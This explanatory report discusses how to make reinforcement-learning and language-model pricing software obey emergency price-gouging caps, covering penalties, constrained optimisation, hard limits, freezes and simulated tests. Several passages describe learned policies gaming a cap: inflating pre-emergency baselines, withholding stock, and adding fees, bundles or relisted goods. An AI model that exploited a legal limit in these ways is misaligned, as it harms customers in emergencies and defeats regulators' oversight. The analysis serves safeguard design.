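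Even if the model were accurate, a seller could keep rewording the question until the model approved the price the seller wanted. The model's approval also wouldn't bind a judge, though a record of a careful check might help when a court sets the penalty. Asking a model to assess 240,000 prices a day would be wasteful. It would make more sense for the model to suggest a ceiling for each group of products once an emergency begins, and for a person to approve the ceilings before the software uses them.

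### A cautious number in place of a vague one

A seller willing to stay well below a vague limit doesn't need to know exactly where it lies. New York's attorney general has partly adopted this approach with the 10% presumption. Regulatory Oversight's *New York AG Proposes Rules to Strengthen Price Gouging Law* (2023) explains that a company above the threshold would have to produce a record of its costs. The threshold also helps the state. *AG Letitia James proposes new rules to protect against price gouging* (Abruzzese, 2023) reports that the office wanted to make gouging simpler to investigate. The 10% figure follows the one used by New York City and many states.

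Keeping a price increase below 10% isn't a guarantee, especially for a large seller. Whether a seller counts as large depends on how a court defines the market, and software can't easily calculate a share of a market whose boundaries are in dispute. The 2023 proposal was stricter than the final 30% rule in one respect. Kelley Drye reported that a firm with more than 10% of a market would have faced the same presumption if there were five or fewer significant competitors.

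A price freeze avoids most of these questions but fails when costs rise. If a case of water that sells for $5.60 now costs the shop $6, the shop will lose money on every case and probably stop ordering it. A better cautious limit is the old price plus any documented increase in cost. If the cost has risen from $4 to $6, the limit is $7.60. This is below the $9.24 that California's formula would allow with a 40% markup, and below Georgia's $8.40. It also keeps the shop's profit at $1.60 a case, and keeping the same profit is a defence in New York.

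The seller has to calculate the limit from costs the law allows. Kelley Drye notes that the 2023 proposal excluded projected future costs, so a shop could not have justified a higher price by saying it expected its next delivery to cost more. The National Law Review adds that an increase would not have been "cost-based" just because it followed an external price index. Many pricing systems use projected costs or an external index. A cautious seller would count only the costs on its invoices and update the limit when a new invoice arrives.

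This caution costs the seller some lawful profit. With ample stock during a hurricane, the lantern shop would make $324 a day less by freezing its price at $60 than by charging California's cap of $66. If lanterns were scarce, customers would hardly notice the difference, because 100 people would want one at $60 and 94 at $66.

The greater harm from a cautious limit is that it discourages help. If the software counts only suppliers' invoices, it leaves out overtime and the cost of sending a truck to another state. A manager could override the limit for such a trip and keep the receipts, but the generators will stay in Vermont if the manager is too busy or too worried about a lawsuit to do that.

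Freezing prices early may cost a seller little. New York's law covers disruptions that are "imminently threatened", so a cautious seller there might freeze prices when forecasters issue a hurricane warning, before the governor acts. If the storm turns away and nobody rushes to the shop, the freeze costs the lantern seller nothing, because $60 was already the most profitable price. If people rush to buy and no law turns out to apply, the freeze costs up to $900 a day. Freezing early also ensures that the records show ordinary prices on any later baseline date.

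Even a complete price freeze may not protect a seller, because New York's statute also compares a price with what the same goods cost elsewhere in the area. A corner shop that has always charged $12 for a case of water, while a nearby supermarket charges $5.60, could keep that price throughout a storm and still have to justify it in court.

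## How can a learned policy be made to obey a price limit?

Suppose the lantern shop has set a limit of $66 for the emergency, 10% above its usual $60. Its learned pricing policy maximises profit, and on the first hurricane day the most profitable price is $90, or $120 if the shop has only 40 lanterns. The shop can penalise prices above $66 during training, limit how often they occur, or block them before customers see them. Only a block can rule out illegal prices entirely, but training still affects how well the shop and its customers do under the block.

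### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the software sells above the limit. A designer might set the penalty equal to the expected legal fine. Suppose overcharging adds $40 to the profit on each sale, the fine is $2,500 and the state catches 1% of illegal sales. The expected fine is $25, so software that maximises expected profit breaks the law and gains an average of $15 a sale. The lawful price earns more only if the state catches over 1.6% of illegal sales, because the expected fine is then more than $40.

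In training, the designer can detect every violation, so the penalty doesn't have to account for the chance of being caught. It still has to exceed the gain from overcharging, which depends on the emergency. With ample stock, a penalty of about $8.50 per illegal sale is enough to keep the lantern shop at $66. With only 40 lanterns, the shop gains $54 on each one by charging $120 instead of $66, so the penalty has to be higher than that.

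A penalty that is slightly too small can be worse than none. When stock is ample, an $8 penalty acts like an $8 rise in the cost of each lantern, and the shop passes half of it on to buyers. The most profitable price becomes $94, $4 more than with no penalty.

A penalty that grows with the overcharge works better. If the reward falls by slightly more than a dollar for every dollar above $66, a sale above the cap never earns more than a sale at the cap, however strong demand is. The penalty should also apply to posted prices that nobody pays. Otherwise the most profitable plan might be to post a price of $200, sell nothing and keep the lanterns until the cap expires.

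In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a flat penalty to train a language model that bargains with several buyers at once. The rules covered the format of its messages, banned prices below the seller's own cost, and allowed each buyer only one item. Any breach gave the whole episode a reward of −1. The model broke a rule in 43.3% of episodes before training and 1.3% afterwards. Most of the improvement came in the first 15 training steps. Kimi-K2.6, a much larger general-purpose model, broke no rules in its reasoning mode, even without this training.

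A 1.3% violation rate, though low for a bargaining experiment, is high when the limit is set by law. If 1.3% of the 240,000 daily prices in the earlier example exceeded the cap, the shop would post 3,120 illegal prices a day.

Regulators could also use learning to set incentives for sellers. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) trains a simulated regulator to choose financial incentives that reduce differences between groups in how often people opt out of insurance or credit. In an emergency, such incentives would have the same weakness as a fine, because a shock can make overcharging more profitable than the regulator expected.

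### Limits on expected violations

A constrained Markov decision process keeps profit and violations separate. The designer defines a cost cₜ, such as the number of illegal sales on day t, and a budget d for its expected total:

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d.

The usual solution is the primal-dual method, which finds the penalty automatically:

1. Start with a penalty λ of zero.
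2. Train the policy for a while on the reward r − λc.
3. Estimate the policy's expected total violations, J.
4. Change λ to λ + η(J − d), or to zero if the result is negative, and return to step 2.

Here η is a small step size. The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. At the solution, λ is the extra profit that one more permitted violation would bring, which is $54 for the shop with 40 lanterns.

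The constraint applies to an expected total, so it can permit very high prices on some days. Suppose the shop allows an average of four illegal sales per hurricane day. The most profitable policy is to charge $66 on nine hurricane days out of ten and $120 on the tenth, when all 40 customers pay $54 over the limit. A limit on the average price has the same flaw, since nine days at $60 and one at $120 average $66.

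Rawat tested the primal-dual method on a simulated factory with a carbon budget of 31.35. Emissions averaged 28.44 with the constraint, compared with 99.08 without it, and the constrained factory earned about 96% of the best profit possible within the budget. But the standard error over ten training runs was 3.60, which implies a standard deviation of about 11, so some runs probably exceeded the budget.

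*A Primal-Dual Online Learning Approach for Dynamic Pricing* (Stradi, Ciampiconi and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a travel site that sells flights and then baggage. The pricing policy must sell tickets to a minimum share of visitors, a constraint meant to discourage overly aggressive prices. One visitor's purchase can offset another's refusal, which is reasonable for a sales target. Such offsetting would not work for a price cap, because selling one customer a cheap lantern doesn't make it legal to overcharge the next.

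Because the number of illegal sales can't be negative, setting the budget d to zero would in theory forbid every violation. But the method's standard guarantee requires some policy that stays strictly below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero. The penalty can then only rise, and the policy may still make occasional illegal sales when training stops.

*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) also points out that these penalties adapt only between training episodes, so if a storm comes after training, the penalty still suits earlier conditions. The alternative is a running penalty that grows with each violation, but it may grow too slowly. In the paper's simplest case, the penalty takes about G/(α(1 − η)) steps to grow large enough, where G is the gain from a violation, α is how fast the penalty grows and η is now the permitted rate of violations. With a gain of $54, a permitted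 rate of 1% and α at $1, that would take about 55 illegal sales, and the shop has only 40 lanterns.

### Hard limits

A hard limit prevents the software from posting an illegal price, provided the limit is correct. One version, clipping, charges the lower of the policy's price and the cap. Another removes forbidden prices from the software's options before it chooses. Liu and colleagues restricted the options this way in the Tmall trial, but they set the range from each item's past prices, not from a legal cap.

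Clipping the software's price to the legal limit can give a different result from having the software choose only among lawful prices. Suppose the limit is $66 and the shop's customers are a mix of bargain hunters and people who will pay a lot. The software estimates a profit of $1,600 at $60, $1,500 at $66 and $1,700 at $90. It would pick $90, which clipping lowers to $66. Choosing only among lawful prices gives $60, which is cheaper for customers and earns the shop an estimated $100 more.

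Choosing prices first and applying the limits afterwards can lose a lot of revenue when the limits link many products. In *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit*, Pham and Mai (2026) optimised the prices of 10 to 100 products at once, without reinforcement learning. Finding the best unconstrained prices and then moving to the nearest permitted ones lost an average of 67% of the achievable revenue, and up to 81%. Their limits covered average and relative prices as well as individual ones, so capping each item's price at a legal maximum should usually lose much less. Capping loses nothing for a single item if its profit has only one peak and its price doesn't affect later sales.

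The order in which the rules are applied also matters. *Constrained Triple-Head Price Optimization (C3PO) Network for Discrete-Choice Models* (Subramanian, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM pricing network that first forces each price within its bounds, then restores the required price order between products, and finally adjusts the average price. These corrections cut average violations by more than half but did not eliminate them. They also made the recommendations less accurate, reducing a score for identifying when to raise or lower prices from 0.49 to 0.43.

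One likely reason for the remaining violations is that a later correction can undo an earlier one. Suppose a shop's own-brand water has a cap of $6.16 and a famous brand has a cap of $6.60, but a business rule requires the famous brand to cost at least $1 more. If the software applies the caps first, the business rule then raises the famous brand to $7.16, so the software has to apply the legal caps last.

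The safest place to enforce the price limit is in a small separate program between the pricing software and the website. This program calculates the highest lawful price and lowers any price above it, whether the price came from a learned policy, a repricer or an employee. An error message that appears when someone types in a price, like the one Airbnb describes for its hosts, would cover only prices entered by hand.

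The program also needs a safe fallback when it receives no usable price. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), 9% of replies from language-model sellers under one prompt contained no readable price, mostly because the model's reasoning ran too long. The simulation then kept the previous price, but in an emergency that price may be illegal. In the earlier West Virginia example, the generator cost $1,200 the day before the declaration, but the limit was $1,100. The program should therefore use the lower of the previous price and the cap.

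The sellers in that experiment also had a stated price ceiling, but it was at least 50% above the monopoly price. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether a language model obeys a ceiling that costs it profit.

### Who gets the lanterns?

The shop has 40 lanterns, and 94 people want one at the capped price of $66, so 54 go without. Without the cap, the lanterns would have gone to the people willing to pay $120. The shop now needs a rationing rule, and if nobody chooses one, lanterns are sold first come, first served.

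The lanterns would then sell out well before evening, and people who shop after work would get nothing. Releasing four lanterns an hour over a ten-hour day would keep some for them. A draw at closing time would give each of the 94 people a 43% chance, but they would have to wait for the result during a hurricane warning. A limit of one per household would stop a reseller from taking ten, but it would not help if all 94 people wanted just one each.

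Software that can't change the price may still choose whom to serve, as with the simulated delivery platform whose fees were frozen. If it controls the queue and its reward is profit, it may favor customers who usually spend more. The rule for whom to serve should therefore be set outside the profit-maximizing software.

In *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set the price and the admission rate together. In their simulated service, people wait for admission and may leave if the price is too high. The controller keeps the share of demand lost this way, averaged over a recent period, below a fixed threshold. The researchers argue that a fairness limit that holds only in expectation can be broken temporarily during demand surges, so they enforce theirs continuously.

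They also limit the queue for the service itself, using a control barrier function. In its basic form, if the queue is q and its maximum is q_max, the remaining room b = q_max − q must satisfy

b′ + λb ≥ 0,

where b′ is the rate at which the room changes and λ now sets how fast the queue may approach its maximum. With room for 20 more people and λ at 0.5 an hour, the queue may grow by at most 10 people an hour. The permitted growth shrinks to zero as the queue fills.

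When demand was heavy, ordinary surge pricing broke the fairness limit by driving out too many price-sensitive users, even though its price was capped. The new controller lowered the price and let more people wait. In a test with a sudden surge, it stayed within the limit and still earned more revenue overall because the congestion was short.

This approach suits a taxi service or a clinic better than a shop that has run out of lanterns, because people in a queue eventually get served. Its guarantee also requires accurate information about how each type of user responds to price, which a disaster may change. It doesn't require knowing how many users of each type are waiting. The designers supplied the controller's model, so the results don't show that a learned policy would do as well.

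### Training with the cap or adding it later

If the shop adds a cap only after training, the software may still plan for prices it can't charge. Suppose a hurricane will arrive tomorrow, and the shop has 40 lanterns and no delivery until after the storm. Demand is normal today and will jump tomorrow. No cap applies today, but tomorrow's cap is $66, based on the price ten days ago.

| | Trained without the cap | Trained with the cap |
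|---|---|---|
| Today's price | $95 | $83 |
| Lanterns sold today | 5 | 17 |
| Lanterns left for tomorrow | 35 | 23 |
| Tomorrow's price | $66 | $66 |
| Revenue over both days | $2,785 | $2,929 |

The policy trained without the cap saves 35 lanterns because it is based on selling them for $125 each. Training with the cap brings in $144 more but leaves fewer lanterns for the day people need them most. A shop owner who cares about customers might prefer the less profitable policy, or use a separate rule to hold some lanterns back.

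Training with the cap can also teach the software to manipulate it. Suppose California's usual baseline applies instead, so tomorrow's limit is 10% above today's price, and the shop has plenty of lanterns today and 40 for tomorrow. Raising today's price from $60 to $82 costs the shop $484 in profit today, but it also raises tomorrow's cap from $66 to $90.20, which brings in $968 more from the 40 lanterns. A policy trained on many such storms would learn to raise prices the day before.

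### Lawful prices that defeat the cap's purpose

A seller trained for profit can learn such tactics without being programmed to use them. The seller in *Learning to Sell* was rewarded for profit, with no explicit reward for choosing good buyers, and it learned to refuse low offers and save items for people who would pay more. It sold 64.7% of its items, compared with 78.1% for GPT-5.4, but captured a larger share of the possible profit. This is good bargaining in an ordinary market, but a seller that does it in an emergency could withhold essential goods from sale.

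To stop the software from raising prices before a declaration, the designer can base the cap used in training on a price the software doesn't control. Once the software is in use, the shop can freeze prices as soon as forecasters issue a warning. It can also apply its own baseline, such as the median price over the past 30 days, whenever that is lower than the legal one.

Pricing software can earn more by withholding stock if the cap will expire while demand is still high. If the shop expects to charge $90 next week, each lantern it holds back earns $24 more than one it sells now at $66. To prevent this, the shop can take availability out of the software's control and have a separate stock system offer every unordered lantern in the warehouse. In training, the reward can value leftover lanterns at no more than the capped price, which removes the gain from waiting.

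Fees, such as the collection charge in the earlier example, can raise what a buyer pays above the cap. So can bundles, such as lanterns sold only with a $30 pack of batteries. The separate price check should therefore run on the total at checkout, with fees frozen at their earlier levels. A bundle should cost no more than the sum of its items' caps, and each item should still be sold separately.

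Relisting goods as new can reset the baseline price. Even if the baseline stays the same, a shop that replaces a $6 pack of 24 bottles with a $6 pack of 20 raises the price per bottle by 20%. The check should identify goods by barcode and maker, and compare prices per unit. During an emergency, only a person should be able to create a listing for protected goods.

Limiting what the software controls also makes it easier to check. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares several levels of detail in taxi pricing, from a separate multiplier for each origin-destination pair to a single multiplier for the whole network. In a city with 50 zones, the most detailed version needs 2,500 multipliers at every step. A taxi company could use those on ordinary days and switch to the single multiplier in an emergency, so that it has only one number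 to compare with the cap.

### Frozen prices and human overrides

If the seller isn't sure that the learned policy will work in an emergency, it can stop using the policy and freeze prices. The frozen price should be the lower of the last ordinary price and the legal limit. It is safer for the freeze to start automatically and last until a person lifts it than to rely on a person to stop automatic pricing. Airbnb took about ten days to disable its pricing tool after the Los Angeles fires began.

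An official declaration, a storm warning or unusual demand should start the freeze. The lantern shop's ordinary sales average 40 a day with a standard deviation of 10, so a threshold of 70 a day would cause a false alarm only about once every two years if sales follow a normal distribution. Because sales can't exceed the stock, the system also needs to track page views or sell-out times.

Any manager on duty should be able to freeze or lower prices immediately, but should need evidence to raise them. For example, a manager who sends a truck to another state for generators could enter the invoices and the cost of the trip, and the separate program would recalculate the limit. If the law's treatment of those costs is unclear, a second person should approve the new limit before it takes effect. The new price should still go through the same check as every other price, so that a typing error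 can't bypass the limit.

### Tests on synthetic disasters

Published tests give little evidence about whether a learned policy would keep to a legal cap in an unfamiliar emergency:

| Study | Constraint | Result | Conditions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Sell* | Bargaining rules, including a price floor | Episodes with a breach fell from 43.3% to 1.3% | Six unfamiliar types of market, with no sudden shock |
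| Subramanian and colleagues | Price bounds, order and average | Average violations fell by more than half | Unfamiliar products and customers, with no disaster |
| Rawat | Expected carbon emissions | Emissions fell from 99.08 to 28.44 | Demand that switched between two familiar levels |
| Stradi and colleagues | Minimum share of visitors who buy | Regret grew more slowly than the number of customers | Stable and changing demand |
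| Chen and colleagues | Share of demand that gives up | Stayed below the threshold when surge pricing did not | Sudden surges, but the controller doesn't learn |

The tests in *Learning to Sell* come fairly close to simulating an unseen shock. In one, each item's value to all buyers changed by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, which never happened in training. The trained seller still earned a higher reward than the other models. But the change applied from the start of each negotiation, and the main comparisons in unfamiliar markets measured reward, profit and matching, not rule-breaking. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their network performs worse when customers respond to price in extreme ways, as they may in a disaster.

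A seller can better test a policy before using it by adapting the simulations in *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (2026), although they don't include price-gouging law. The simulations cover demand shocks, supply shocks and both together. Every policy faces the same customers, shock timing and supply problems, so any difference in results comes from the policy. The paper also compares results separately for the disruption and the recovery.

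A seller would need to add legal events to these simulations:

- a declaration at noon that sets the baseline date ten days earlier
- an extension on the day the cap was due to expire
- a supplier's price increase halfway through the emergency
- a failure in the data feed that reports declarations

The test should count illegal offers as well as illegal sales, and measure how long the last illegal price stays online after a declaration. It should also record fees, unsold stock, the number of customers who go without, and prices in the week before the emergency, since these would reveal the evasions above. Some kinds of disaster should appear only in the test, so that the policy faces a shock it was not trained on.

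Robust training, which prepares a policy for the worst conditions within a chosen range, may help only a little. Rawat simulated a household that saves in case its income falls, then made low incomes much more common than in training. The most cautious robust policy closed about a fifth of the gap between an ordinary policy and one designed for the new odds. Rawat also describes training against an adversary, a second program trained to make the first one fail. A seller could use an adversary in testing to search for the storm dates, stock levels and baseline rules that produce the most violations.

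If a policy posts no illegal price in 3,000 independent simulated emergencies, the seller can be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 emergencies of the same kind. But a real hurricane may differ from all 3,000 simulations. The seller can at least test the separate price check on the live system by declaring a mock emergency on a quiet day, setting a cap below some current prices, and timing how long the last price above the cap takes to disappear.
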